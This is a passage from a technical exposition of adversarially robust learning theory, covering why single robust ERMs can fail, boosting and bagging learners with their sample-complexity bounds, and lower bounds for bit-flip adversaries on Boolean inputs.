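Three hypotheses fit the sample, but only h₃₄ is robust on the whole distribution. The learner cannot tell which one to choose, because the sample would be the same if the distribution's second input were x₃ or x₄, and then the right choice would be h₂₄ or h₂₃, respectively. Each of the three hypotheses has a robust risk of 0 on one of the possible distributions and 50% on the other two, an average of 33%. A hypothesis that fails on x₁ would do worse.

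With more examples the learner would soon see both inputs, so a lower bound for larger samples requires a larger class. For a sample of size m, take 3m inputs, let every hypothesis fail to be robust on exactly m of them, and let the distribution be uniform over 2m of them. One hypothesis fails only on the m inputs outside the distribution, so the problem is realizable. The learner sees at most half of the 2m inputs. Even if its hypothesis is robust on every input it has seen, that hypothesis fails on m of the others, and the learner has no information about which of those others belong to the distribution. Its robust risk, averaged over the possible distributions, is therefore at least 1/4. It follows that for some distribution the risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

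A single class can contain one such block for every m. The hypotheses in each block label the inputs of all other blocks 0, so they are useless there. This class still has VC dimension 1, but no finite number of examples is enough for a proper learner. An improper learner could do well on any one block by labelling every point 1, which a majority vote among any three of that block's hypotheses would also do.

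The distribution in this result may depend on m, and a much larger sample would reveal all the inputs of any one distribution in the proof. No fixed distribution could make every proper learner fail in the realizable setting, because one of those learners always outputs the right hypothesis for that distribution.

A particular RERM, however, can fail on one fixed distribution no matter how large the sample is. Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and all have label 1. For each finite set F of inputs, let h_F label every point 1 except that, for each x outside F, it gives the other label to one private point in U(x). The class consists of every h_F and the hypothesis that labels every point 1, and its VC dimension is again 1. After any sample S, h_S has no robust loss on the training data, so an RERM may return it, but its robust risk is 100%.

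### How artificial the construction is

Montasser and colleagues use an ordinary adversary in the proof, with balls of a fixed radius in n-dimensional space, so the difficulty comes entirely from the hypothesis class. The class is unusual because each hypothesis is wrong only at isolated points, and an enormous number of hypotheses differ only at such points. If a hypothesis with a continuous score were clearly wrong at a point, it would also be wrong at nearby points.

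The isolated points are not essential. In *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023) build a similar class whose hypotheses err on regions of positive volume.

The number of samples needed depends on the number of private points. With N inputs in the first construction, each perturbation set contains 2^(N−1) private points, so log₂ k is about N, and d_U equals N. This agrees with the bound of order d·log k and shows that proper learning cannot avoid the log k factor in general. For finite perturbation sets, the number of samples can therefore be large, but it is finite whenever d is finite.

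For a fixed neural network architecture with ReLU units and ℓ∞ balls, d_U is also finite. The condition that some z in U(x) makes the network err can be written as a formula with finitely many polynomial inequalities in the weights, x and z. By a theorem of Tarski, this formula has an equivalent without z, and classes defined by such formulas have finite VC dimension. Some finite number of samples is therefore enough for robust ERM on any one such architecture, but the resulting bounds can be too large to be of much practical help. Montasser and colleagues left open whether proper and improper robust learning differ greatly for particular classes of networks.

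The failure also reflects the lack of a hypothesis in the class that matches the majority vote. In the version with six hypotheses, at most one labels any given point 0, so a vote among all six labels every point 1 by at least five to one, but no member of the class labels every point 1. The projection number κ measures this deficiency. It is the smallest whole number κ ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of hypotheses from H, some member of H agrees with the majority vote wherever fewer than a fraction 1/κ of the collection disagrees with it. For thresholds κ = 2, because a majority vote among thresholds is itself a threshold (if there is a tie, a threshold in the middle works). For the six hypotheses κ is at least 6, and for the infinite class it is infinite.

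Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that a finite κ makes proper robust learning possible for every choice of perturbation sets. In the realizable setting, their learner needs

(κ·d·log κ + log(1/δ))/ε

examples, up to a constant factor. It trains RERMs on many parts of the sample and then looks for a member of H close to their vote, so this result doesn't show that a single RERM would succeed.

### Competing against a stronger adversary

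One way to make the problem easier is to lower the standard that the learner has to meet. In learning with tolerance, which Hanneke and Shaeiri credit to Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), the adversary uses U(x) but the learner is compared with the best hypothesis under a larger set V(x). The goal is

R_U(ĥ) ≤ min_{h ∈ H} R_V(h) + ε,

where the subscript shows which perturbation set the risk refers to. Typically U(x) is a ball of radius ρ and V(x) a ball of radius (1 + γ)ρ. With γ = 0.1, a learner facing a budget of 8 would only have to match the best robust risk at a budget of 8.8.

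Tolerance alone does not remove the counterexample. If the inputs are far enough apart that the larger balls don't overlap either, the right hypothesis is also robust on the larger balls, and the same proof works. Hanneke and Shaeiri report that Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) showed that fully proper learning is impossible in general under tolerance, even with d = 1.

Single RERMs do become reliable if hypotheses cannot err at isolated points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023) proved a result of this kind, and Raman and colleagues give a version with a short proof. They assume that whenever h errs at a point of U(x), it errs throughout some ball of radius r that contains the point and lies inside V(x). They show that linear classifiers with ℓ_p balls have this property. Now choose a finite set C(x) of points in V(x), dense enough for every such ball to contain at least one of them. An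 error in U(x) then implies an error in C(x), and an error in C(x) is an error in V(x). The three robust losses satisfy

loss under U ≤ loss under C ≤ loss under V.

Since C(x) is finite, the loss under C has a VC dimension of order d·log k, where k is the number of points in C(x), and uniform convergence holds for it. Let ĥ be an RERM for the larger set V. The risk of ĥ under U is at most its risk under C, which is close to its average loss under C on the sample. That average is at most its average loss under V, which is no larger than the best hypothesis's average loss under V because ĥ minimizes that loss. The learner never has to compute C(x), which appears only in the proof.

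For ℓ∞ balls with γ = 0.1 and r = 0.05ρ, 22 values per coordinate are enough, so k = 22^n. Log₂ k is about 45 in 10 dimensions and about 3,500 for 784 pixels. The bound is finite even though the balls contain infinitely many points, but it grows with the input dimension.

The result supports training against a somewhat larger budget than the one expected at test time. But the guarantee compares ĥ with the best risk at the larger budget, which may be considerably higher if many inputs lie near the boundary between classes.

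Without the assumption on the hypotheses, the 2025 work of Ashtiani and colleagues uses an "almost proper" learner, whose output may lie outside H but resembles one of its members. In the counterexample, for instance, one could replace each label with the most common label in a small ball around the point, which would erase the private points. Montasser quotes the resulting sample complexity as

(d·(log d + n·log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ))/ε,

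up to logarithmic factors. The term in γ grows only logarithmically as the tolerance shrinks, but the bound becomes infinite at γ = 0.

### Losses between average and worst case

The other way to make the problem easier is to change the loss. Let p(h, x) be the probability that h mislabels a point drawn from U(x) under some chosen distribution. A softer loss, which Raman and colleagues take from work by Robey and others, counts an error only if p(h, x) is greater than a threshold τ, such as 1%.

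Raman and colleagues prove that, for every τ from 0 up to but not including 1, some class with d = 1 still has no proper learner, even when the perturbation sets are ℓ_p balls and the points are drawn uniformly. Isolated points have no volume, so their construction replaces the earlier private points with small private regions. Every hypothesis mislabels the same region of each ball, which takes up exactly a fraction τ of it. Each hypothesis also has private regions in some of the balls, and any such region, however small, pushes p above the threshold.

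The difficulty comes from the sharp threshold, where a tiny change in p can change the loss from 0 to 1. Raman and colleagues show that ordinary ERM works for losses that change gradually with p, such as min(p/τ, 1). With τ = 0.01, a hypothesis that mislabels 0.2% of U(x) has a loss of 0.2. For any fixed way of perturbing the inputs, the labelings H can produce on the perturbed sample are no more complex than those it can produce on ordinary inputs, and averaging over many perturbations does not increase this complexity. The sample size is of order d/(τ²ε²), up to logarithms, so it grows as τ shrinks and the loss approaches the worst-case loss.

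The same idea yields a guarantee for RERM, which minimises the worst-case loss on the sample, for any class with finite d. With a sample size again of order d/(τ²ε²), the share of new inputs on which its hypothesis mislabels more than a fraction τ of U(x) is at most the lowest worst-case robust risk in H plus ε. The guarantee also covers the class that no proper learner can robustly learn, where the perturbations that an RERM still mislabels have zero volume.

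The sample sizes are large even for moderate thresholds. With d = 100 and ε = 0.05, d/(τ²ε²) is 4 million for τ = 0.1 and 400 million for τ = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Such a guarantee also offers limited protection against evasion, because an attacker searches for mislabelled points instead of drawing at random. For a linear classifier on 784 pixels with weights of equal size a, where each pixel changes by +ρ or −ρ, the worst attack shifts the score 28 times as much as a typical random change. If an input has a margin of 140·ρ·a, the attack succeeds easily, but only about three in ten million random changes cause an error. The softer loss would count this input as an error only if τ were below about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which would make the factor 1/τ² in the sample size at least about 10¹³.

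## Taking a majority vote over many robust ERMs

A robust ERM can fail on new data because the adversary needs only one mislabelled point in U(x). Suppose a learner trains 101 robust ERMs on different samples, and each mislabels a single point of U(x), but no two mislabel the same one. An adversary can fool each of them individually, so each has a robust loss of 1 on this example. But at every point of U(x) at least 100 of them are right, so their majority vote labels all of U(x) correctly.

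To fool the vote, the adversary has to find one point z at which at least half of the hypotheses err together. Montasser expresses the difference through the order of two operations. Let ĥ_S be the RERM trained on a random sample S. The expected robust risk of a single RERM is

E_(x,y) E_S [ max_{z ∈ U(x)} 1[ĥ_S(z) ≠ y] ],

where the adversary picks z to suit the particular ĥ_S. For a vote, the relevant quantity is

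E_(x,y) [ max_{z ∈ U(x)} Pr_S(ĥ_S(z) ≠ y) ],

where the same z has to work against RERMs from many samples. For the class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can robustly learn, a single RERM's expected risk can stay above a constant at every sample size. The quantity for the vote shrinks toward zero as m grows, for every class with finite d in the realizable setting.

### The boosting learner of 2019

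The 2019 paper by Montasser and colleagues that contains this counterexample also proves that an improper learner can robustly learn every class with finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation sets. The learner works as follows:

1. Train an RERM on every subset of about d training examples. The results form a pool of hypotheses.
2. Collect all perturbations of all training examples, group together the points at which exactly the same pool members err, and keep one point from each group.
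3. Use boosting to find a vote among pool members that is right at every kept point.
4. Thin this vote to about d* hypotheses.

The points must be grouped because the perturbation sets may be infinite. The dual VC dimension d* limits how many different patterns of error the points can produce on a finite pool.

Boosting builds a vote in rounds. Each round puts more weight on the points that earlier hypotheses got wrong and adds a hypothesis that does well under the new weights. For this to work, some hypothesis in the pool must err on less than a third of the weight, however the kept points are weighted. Ordinary PAC learning guarantees that, for any weighting, there are about d kept points such that every hypothesis in H that labels them correctly errs on less than a third of the weight. Each of these points is a perturbation of some training example. The pool contains the RERM trained on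 those examples, which labels all their perturbations correctly and therefore meets the error bound.

After enough rounds, each kept point is classified correctly by at least 5/9 of the chosen hypotheses, and so is every perturbation of every training example. We can select about d* of these hypotheses so that the correct fraction changes by less than 1/18 at any point. The fraction then stays above 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, so the majority vote of the selected hypotheses still makes no robust errors on the training set.

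A perfect training score alone would prove little, because votes form a richer class than H. The guarantee for new data comes from compression. The thinned vote has about d* members, each trained on about d examples, so anyone with those k ≈ d·d* examples could rebuild it. There are at most m^k ways to choose k examples in order, and the counting argument for finite classes then works with k·ln m in place of ln|H|. Up to a constant factor, the resulting sample size is

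(d·d*/ε)·log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε

in the realizable setting. In the agnostic setting it is of order d·d*/ε², up to logarithms and the usual term in δ.

For linear classifiers d* = d, so the leading factor in the bound is d². For some classes d* = 2^(d+1) − 1, which makes the bound exponential in d. The learner is also far too slow to run, because with 1,000 training examples and subsets of size 10, building the pool would take about 2.6 × 10^23 runs of RERM.

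### The one-inclusion graph and a conjecture

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, looked for the learner that needs the fewest examples for a given H and U. They first proved that the 2019 learner can fail where another learner succeeds. The 2019 learner, like adversarial training, is "local", meaning that it uses only the perturbation sets of the training examples.

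Their example has three points aᵢ, bᵢ and zᵢ for each number i. Every hypothesis labels aᵢ as 1 and bᵢ as 0, and the class contains every possible labelling of the points zᵢ. A coin toss decides whether zᵢ belongs to U(aᵢ) or U(bᵢ), which determines whether its correct label is 1 or 0. If the data are uniform over 3m such pairs (aᵢ, bᵢ), a sample of size m misses at least two thirds of the pairs. For a missed pair, a local learner can only guess the label of zᵢ. Half the time it guesses wrong, and the adversary can then fool it on one of the pair's two examples. Its expected robust risk is at least 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6. A learner that knows U everywhere needs no training data, because it can look up which perturbation set contains zᵢ. (The VC dimension of this class is infinite, so the example doesn't contradict the 2019 guarantee.)

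To use this global information, Montasser and colleagues defined a graph whose vertices are all the datasets of size m on which some member of H has zero robust loss. An edge joins two datasets if they differ in a single example and the two versions of that example have opposite labels but share a perturbation z. A learner given the other m − 1 examples and asked to label z cannot determine which of the two datasets is the real one. Putting an arrow on the edge fixes in advance which label the learner will give.

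If the arrow points away from the real dataset, the learner makes an error. When the learner leaves out each example in turn and predicts it from the rest, it therefore makes at most as many errors as there are examples with outgoing arrows. The best learner of this kind directs the arrows to minimize the largest number of such examples in any dataset. With 2m − 1 examples, its worst expected robust risk over all realizable distributions is at most four times the lowest that any learner can achieve with m examples.

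The graph also yields a dimension that is finite exactly when H is robustly learnable with respect to U. Dividing this dimension by ε gives the realizable sample complexity, up to logarithms. But the graph may be infinite, so this is hardly a practical algorithm. In 2022, the best general bound on the dimension in terms of the VC dimension was about d·d*. Montasser and colleagues conjectured that the dimension is at most a constant times d, which would remove the exponential gap between ordinary and robust learning.

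### Bagging with bootstrap samples

Montasser proved the conjecture in August 2026 with a much simpler learner. Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains the same method on many random resamples of the data and takes a vote. Montasser applies it to robust ERMs:

1. Choose a number t at random between m/4 and m − 1.
2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t training examples.
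3. Train an RERM on them.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 N times and output the majority vote.

In the realizable setting, with N of order d* + log(1/δ), the vote has a robust risk of order

(d + log(1/δ))/m

with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample complexity is therefore of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, as in ordinary learning, for every choice of perturbation sets. The log k factor for perturbation sets with k points disappears, as does the dependence on input dimension in the bounds for learning with tolerance.

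The proof's main idea is to fix the adversary's choices in advance. Let φ be a rule that sends each input x to one point φ(x) of U(x). For a fixed φ, the functions h(φ(x)) have VC dimension at most d, because φ only changes where the learner evaluates h. Every RERM labels all of U(x) correctly for each training input x, including φ(x). Ordinary learning theory therefore limits how often RERMs err at φ(x) on new inputs.

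Let φ(x) be the point in U(x) where the largest share of RERMs err. This point depends on the distribution and the RERM rule, but not on any particular sample, so the bound still applies. The argument fails for a single RERM because its worst point changes with the sample.

The dual VC dimension d* affects only the number of RERM calls. A vote among N RERMs has to approximate the vote over all possible resamples at every point of the input space at once. Uniform convergence for the dual class shows that about d* RERMs are enough. They can be trained in parallel, whereas each round of boosting has to wait for the previous one.

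In the agnostic setting, Montasser uses an existing reduction to the realizable case. The learned predictor's robust risk exceeds the best in H by an amount of order √((d·log²m + log(1/δ))/m), which is larger than in ordinary learning by a logarithmic factor.

### Some classes need about d* calls

Montasser also proves that the number of calls cannot be much smaller in general. For every d and m, he constructs a family of classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1. The learner does not know which class it faces and can get information about the class's hypotheses only by calling an RERM. If it makes at most d* − 1 calls, then for some class in the family and some realizable distribution, the learner's robust risk exceeds 20% with probability at least 1/3.

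The case d = 1, where d* = 3, shows why two calls can be too few. The class contains many hypotheses f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Some points have the correct label 1, and at each of these at most one hypothesis errs. The others have the correct label 0, again with at most one hypothesis in error. Suppose the two calls return f₁ and f₂. Let u be the point with label 1 that only f₁ gets wrong, and v the point with label 0 that only f₂ gets wrong:

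| Point | Correct label | f₁ | f₂ | Every other hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| v | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both returned hypotheses give u and v the same label, so the learner cannot use them to tell the two points apart. The input space consists of many blocks, each with its own copy of these points in a random order, and most blocks do not appear in the sample. In a new block, the learner can only guess which point is u, and the adversary fools it about half the time. Any third hypothesis would prevent these errors, since a majority vote among the three is right at both points. For general d, at most (d* − 1)/2 hypotheses err at any point the adversary can use, so a majority vote among any d* different hypotheses is always right.

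One hypothesis in the class is robust on the whole distribution, and a single call that returned it would be enough. Montasser makes the class so large relative to m that fewer than d* calls will almost certainly miss it, so he needs a new family for each sample size. Each class is finite, so a single RERM would succeed on it with a much larger sample. A learner that could inspect the class directly could also take a vote without any calls. Montasser notes that in ordinary learning, a majority vote among three independent ERMs already achieves the optimal rate.

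### The leave-one-out proof

In September 2026 Hanneke and Shaeiri published a different, independently found proof of the realizable rate. Their method, binomial bagging, keeps each training example with probability 1/2 and trains an RERM on the result. The idealised version takes a majority vote over the RERMs for all 2^m subsets of the training set.

We can estimate how this vote does on new data by removing one example i from the sample, taking the vote over all subsets of the other m − 1 examples, and testing it on (xᵢ, yᵢ). We count i as a mistake if an adversary can fool the vote on this example. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that if some member of H has zero robust loss on the sample, at most 60d examples are mistakes, however large m is.

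For each of the q mistakes i, the proof fixes a witness zᵢ, a point of U(xᵢ) that the vote without example i mislabels. It then counts how many subsets produce errors at these witnesses.

1. Half of all subsets omit example i, and at least half of their RERMs err at zᵢ, since the vote does. At least a quarter of all subsets therefore err at each witness, which means that an average subset errs at q/4 or more of the q witnesses.
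2. If fewer than 1/16 of the subsets erred at q/5 or more witnesses, the average would be below q/4. So at least 1/16 of them err at q/5 or more.
3. The witnesses are q fixed points. By Sauer's lemma, members of H can produce at most M ≤ (eq/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers on them when q ≥ d. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least a fraction 1/(16M) of all subsets.
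4. If a subset contains example i, its RERM is right everywhere in U(xᵢ), including at zᵢ. A subset can therefore produce this pattern only if it omits every example whose witness the pattern marks as wrong. At most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets omit all of these examples.

Combining steps 3 and 4 gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16M ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side grows only as a power of q, so q cannot be large. The inequality fails at q = 60d. For example, if d = 1 and q = 60, there are at most 61 patterns. At least one in 976 subsets would have to produce the same pattern of 12 or more errors, but only one in 4,096 subsets omits 12 given examples.

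Step 3 is why the bound depends on d and not on the VC dimension of the robust losses. A witness against the vote is a single point, and the proof tests every RERM at that point. Analysing a single RERM would require letting the witness change with the hypothesis, and the number of patterns could then be as large as 2^q even when d = 1.

The left-out example has the same distribution as a new one, so the expected robust risk of the vote trained on m − 1 examples is at most 60d/m. For the class with d = 1 that no proper learner can learn, about 6,000 examples are enough to bring this expected risk down to at most 1%.

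To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri compute a vote from the first t examples for each t from about m/4 to m − 1, and then take a majority vote among these votes. If the final classifier errs at z, at least half of the votes err there, so its robust risk is at most twice the average robust risk of the votes. This gives the optimal rate of (d + log(1/δ))/m.

Training on all 2^m subsets is impossible, but for each t, O(d* + log(m/δ)) random subsets are enough to estimate each label's share of the vote to within 1/4 at every point. To allow for that inaccuracy, the proof also counts examples on which only a quarter of the RERMs err at a common witness, and there are still only O(d) of these. Montasser's algorithm needs fewer calls because it draws a new t for each RERM instead of computing a separate vote for every t.

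### Learning the threshold in the agnostic setting

When no member of H has zero robust risk, an RERM may err at the witness of a kept example, and a simple majority can make too many errors. Suppose the best hypothesis makes r robust errors on the sample. The RERMs could also average r errors each at the witnesses, with half of them wrong on each of 2r examples. A majority vote might then be wrong on all 2r.

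Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore keep the score b(x), the share of RERMs that label x as 1, and choose the threshold from data. They average the scores from the votes on the first t examples, for t from about m/3 to 2m/3. They then pick the threshold with the fewest robust errors on the last third of the sample.

If a share p of the RERMs is wrong at the worst point of U(x), a threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 errs on x with probability p. In the case above, a random threshold makes r errors on average, so at least one threshold makes at most r.

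The proof compares kept examples with omitted ones. On the examples it keeps, an RERM makes no more robust errors than the best hypothesis for the whole sample. That hypothesis makes r/2 robust errors on them on average. A Rademacher bound limits how much worse the RERMs do at the witnesses of omitted examples. Summed over the sample, the shares p of RERMs that are wrong total at most r plus a term of order √(dm). Ignoring the first α of each share replaces √(dm) with d/α, which doesn't grow with m, and the proof chooses the best α at the end.

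With R* for the lowest robust risk in H, the final guarantee is

R(ĥ) ≤ R* + C·( √(R*·(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m ).

This gives a sample complexity of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², without Montasser's extra logarithms, and a smaller one when R* is small. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and the δ term, learning requires about 30,000 examples when R* = 0.3 and about 1,000 when R* = 0.01.

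### Comparing the bounds

The following table compares the sample sizes for d = 10 and ε = 0.01, first for a class with d* = d and then for one with the largest possible d*, 2,047. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the terms in δ.

| Learner | Setting | Formula | d* = 10 | d* = 2,047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting, 2019 | realizable | d·d*/ε | 10,000 | 2,047,000 |
| Bagging, 2026 | realizable | d/ε | 1,000 | 1,000 |
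| Boosting, 2019 | agnostic | d·d*/ε² | 1,000,000 | 204,700,000 |
| Bagging, 2026 | agnostic | d/ε² | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The formulas are better for comparing learners than for planning an experiment. The constant of 60 from the leave-one-out proof raises the realizable figure from 1,000 to 60,000, and even that sample size only bounds the expected risk. Montasser's vote would also take far less computation, needing about 2,000 RERM calls when d* = 2,047, while the 2019 learner would need more than 10^56 for its own sample size.

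No learner can improve on the bagging rates by more than a constant factor for all perturbation sets, because ordinary learning is the special case U(x) = {x}. In the worst case over distributions, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. For particular distributions, such as certain Gaussian models, it can still need many more.

A vote is also unnecessary for many classes. A single RERM can learn the 2^100 spam rules from about 1,480 messages at ε = 0.05, by the finite-class argument, while the bound 60d/m would require 120,000 because d = 100. For linear classifiers with norm-ball attacks, the robust losses have the same VC dimension as the class itself, so voting can improve the general realizable bound for RERM by at most a logarithmic factor.

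### From robust ERMs to trained networks

Both 2026 papers are preprints and contain proofs but no experiments. Two separate arguments support the realizable rate, and one of them is short enough to check by hand. The optimal agnostic rate depends on Hanneke and Shaeiri's longer proof, which uses a lemma from another 2026 paper to choose the threshold.

The theorems assume that H has finite VC dimension, that training and test examples come from the same distribution, and that the learner knows U(x) well enough to compute an exact RERM. The VC dimension d of a neural network with ten million weights is typically at least tens of millions. With m = 50,000 training images, d/m is far above 1 and the bound is vacuous. If d* were of similar size, the theorem would also require a vote among millions of networks.

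Adversarial training does not compute an exact RERM either. Step 4 of the leave-one-out proof requires each RERM to be correct on all of U(xᵢ) for every example it keeps, but a PGD search may have missed the witness zᵢ. In the agnostic argument, if every training run ends within η of the lowest possible robust training error, the same calculation gives a risk bound that is only about η larger. For a deep network, however, η is usually unknown.

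Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would improve their robustness on new data or reduce robust overfitting. A vote helps only where the networks err at different points, and the adversarial examples of Szegedy and colleagues often fooled several networks at once. Those networks were trained in the ordinary way, so adversarially trained ones may share fewer errors. A direct test would have to attack the vote as a whole and compare it with a single network trained with the same amount of computation. For example, training 20 networks with 7-step PGD, each on half the data for the usual number of passes, takes about 80 times as many gradient computations as ordinary training of one network.

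## Learning from random examples alone

The bagging guarantees hold under the constant-in-the-ball definition. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, a labelled example gives only the label of x, so the learner must infer the true labels of the other points in U(x) from the rest of the data.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, studied this problem for n-bit strings in which the adversary may flip up to ρ bits. The target concept c belongs to a known class, and the labels contain no noise. A learner is efficient if the number of examples it needs is at most polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. The learner may be improper and use unlimited computing time. All robust risks below are exact-in-the-ball unless stated otherwise.

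### Two targets that agree on all the data

A dictator is a function that copies one bit of its input. Let c₁ copy the first bit and c₂ the second, and suppose that these two bits are always equal under D. Then c₁ and c₂ agree on every example, so the labelled sample is the same whichever is the target. But they disagree if an adversary flips one of the two bits.

Whatever hypothesis h the learner outputs, h must be wrong for one of the two targets at any point where they disagree. Writing R(h, c) for the robust risk of h when c is the target, this gives

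R(h, c₁) + R(h, c₂) ≥ R(c₁, c₂).

The right side is 1 for the two dictators, so h has a robust risk of at least 50% for one of them, no matter how many examples the learner has seen. Ordinary learning doesn't have this problem, because c₁ and c₂ both have zero error for either target.

The same trick works for nearly every class. Gourdeau and colleagues call a class trivial if it contains at most two functions for each n and these differ at every point. A function and its negation form a trivial class, and one example is enough to tell which of them is the target. Any other class contains two functions c₁ and c₂ that agree at some point x and disagree at another point x′. The proof of impossibility then takes three steps:

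1. Turn x into x′ one bit at a time. Since c₁ and c₂ agree at the start and disagree at the end, there must be a step from a point z where they agree to a neighbour z′ where they disagree.
2. Let D produce z every time. Every example is then z, with the same label under both targets.
3. Let the adversary flip the one bit that turns z into z′. Whichever label h gives z′, it is wrong for one of the targets, and for that target the robust risk of h is 100%.

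A learner that guesses at random still has an expected robust risk of at least 50% for one of the targets. So no non-trivial class is robustly learnable under every distribution, even if the adversary can flip only one bit.

To avoid the objection that it is unfair to test the learner at z′, which D never produces, Gourdeau and colleagues use a distribution that gives every string a positive probability. Each bit that c₁ or c₂ depends on matches z with probability 1 − η, for a tiny η. With 100 such bits and η = 10⁻⁹, the chance that even one of a million examples differs from z in any of these bits is at most 10%. A large enough sample would separate the two targets, but no polynomial sample size is enough if η shrinks faster than any power of 1/n.

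These distributions are still artificial, and Gourdeau calls them "badly-behaved, and quite unnatural". If two features always have the same value, an input in which they differ may not represent anything real, and she doubts it is fair to require a correct answer on such an input. The impossibility result therefore mainly shows that robust learning in this sense needs some assumption about the distribution.

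### An exponential lower bound under the uniform distribution

Under the uniform distribution, every string is equally likely, so random examples can come from any part of the input space. Robust learning can still need a very large sample, even for monotone conjunctions, the spam rules considered earlier, which label a message 1 if it contains every word on a certain list. Let c₁ and c₂ be two such rules with 2ρ words each and no word in common.

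1. A random message contains all the words on a given list with probability 2^(−2ρ) = 4^(−ρ). Both rules label a whole sample of m messages 0 with probability (1 − 4^(−ρ))^(2m). This is at least 1/2 as long as m is no more than about 0.35·4^ρ.
2. At least half of all messages contain ρ or more of the words on the second list. The adversary can add the missing words to such a message, so that c₂ labels it 1. Unless the message already contained the whole first list, c₁ still labels it 0. So R(c₁, c₂) is at least (1 − 4^(−ρ))/2, which is nearly 50%.
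3. Choose the target by a coin toss. With probability at least 1/2, both rules label the whole sample 0, and the learner cannot tell which is the target. Its robust risk, averaged over the two targets, is then at least half of R(c₁, c₂), or nearly 25%.

The learner's expected robust risk is therefore at least about 12.5% for one of the two targets, unless m exceeds 0.35·4^ρ. This pair is easy in ordinary learning, because the rule "nothing is spam" misclassifies only one message in 4^ρ.

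The 2019 paper used this argument to show that no learner is efficient if ρ grows faster than log n. In 2022 Gourdeau and colleagues stated it as a lower bound of order 2^ρ on the number of examples. Gourdeau notes that 2^ρ is a valid bound from ρ = 2 onwards, and that 2^(κρ) is valid for any κ < 2 once ρ is large enough. The table shows how quickly these numbers grow:

| Budget ρ | Smallest n for the proof | 2^ρ | 0.35·4^ρ |
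|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 1,024 | about 363,000 |
| 20 | 80 | 1,048,576 | about 380 billion |
| 30 | 120 | 1,073,741,824 | about 4 × 10^17 |

For comparison, ordinary learning of these rules with n = 120 takes about 1,760 examples at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, by the counting argument for finite classes.

The lower bound also applies to every larger class, since a learner for the larger class would also have to handle these two targets. Linear classifiers are one such class, because "contains all 20 words" means that the count of those words present is at least 20, and this count is a weighted sum compared with a threshold.

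### How an error region expands

The error region is the set of inputs on which h and c disagree, and its probability is the ordinary error of h. The robust risk is the probability that an input lies within ρ flips of the error region. In the spam example, the error region is tiny, but about half of all messages lie within ρ flips of it.

Diochnos and colleagues showed that under the uniform distribution, an adversary that can flip on the order of √n of an input's n bits can raise the error from 1% to 50%, for any hypothesis and target. With n = 10,000, about 120 flips are enough. Their proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which implies that among sets of a given size, the sets containing all strings within r flips of a centre expand the least. Even these sets expand quickly once r approaches n/2, because most strings differ from the centre in close to n/2 bits.

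*Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (2019), by the same researchers, applies this idea to sample sizes. Under the uniform distribution, if an error region has probability at least e^(−2ρ²/n), then at least half of all inputs can be moved into it with ρ bit flips. If a class contains two concepts that disagree on a region about this small, a learner needs roughly e^(2ρ²/n) examples before it is likely to see a point on which they differ. Gourdeau and colleagues give the resulting lower bound for bit strings as 2^Ω(ρ²/n).

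This bound applies to many more classes than the bound for conjunctions, and to a broad family of distributions that includes Gaussians, but it is trivial until ρ reaches about √n. With n = 10,000 and ρ = 100, the exponent ρ²/n is 1, while the bound for conjunctions is 2^100, or about 10^30. With ρ = 1,000, the exponent is 100, up to a constant factor, so the general bound also far exceeds the size of any real dataset.

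For small budgets, the expansion depends on the shape of the error region. Suppose h errs on exactly those messages that contain all of t given words, and ρ = 10. Under the uniform distribution, the two risks are:

| Number of words t | Ordinary error | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in a million | 58.8% |
| 30 | 1 in a billion | 4.9% |
| 40 | 1 in a trillion | 0.11% |

So a low ordinary error guarantees a low robust risk for this type of region, but only if it is extremely low. The positive results all depend on a guarantee of this kind.

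### Log-Lipschitz distributions

Gourdeau and colleagues prove most of their positive results for log-Lipschitz distributions, which Awasthi and colleagues introduced in 2013. A distribution is α-log-Lipschitz if flipping one bit changes the probability of a string by at most a factor of α. The uniform distribution has α = 1. If the bits are independent and each equals 1 with probability between 1/3 and 2/3, then α = 2. The definition allows some dependence between bits but excludes bits that always agree, as in the example with the two dictators.

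Let η = 1/(1 + α). Each bit then takes either value with probability at least η, whatever the values of the other bits. Any given setting of t bits therefore has probability between η^t and (1 − η)^t. The lower limit ensures that random examples reveal any error that depends on only a few bits. The upper limit makes it unlikely that an input nearly meets a long list of conditions, so an adversary with a small budget can seldom make the input meet them all.

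The assumption is less realistic for emails. If a word occurs in 1% of messages, α must be at least 99 and η at most 0.01. The sample sizes in the theorems contain powers of 1/η, so they become enormous for such an α.

### Why an ordinary learner is enough for conjunctions

Against a budget of order log n, the textbook learner for monotone conjunctions is already robust. It starts with a list of all n words, and whenever a message labelled 1 lacks a word on its list, it deletes that word. It never deletes a word that belongs to the true list, so its only possible mistake is to label a message 0 when the true label is 1. Gourdeau and colleagues then distinguish two cases according to the length L of the true list:

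- If L is small, the learner finds the true list. For any unnecessary word, a random message contains the whole true list and lacks that word with probability at least η^(L+1). After (ln n + ln(1/δ))/η^(L+1) examples, the learner has deleted every unnecessary word with probability at least 1 − δ. Its hypothesis then equals c everywhere and has no robust risk.
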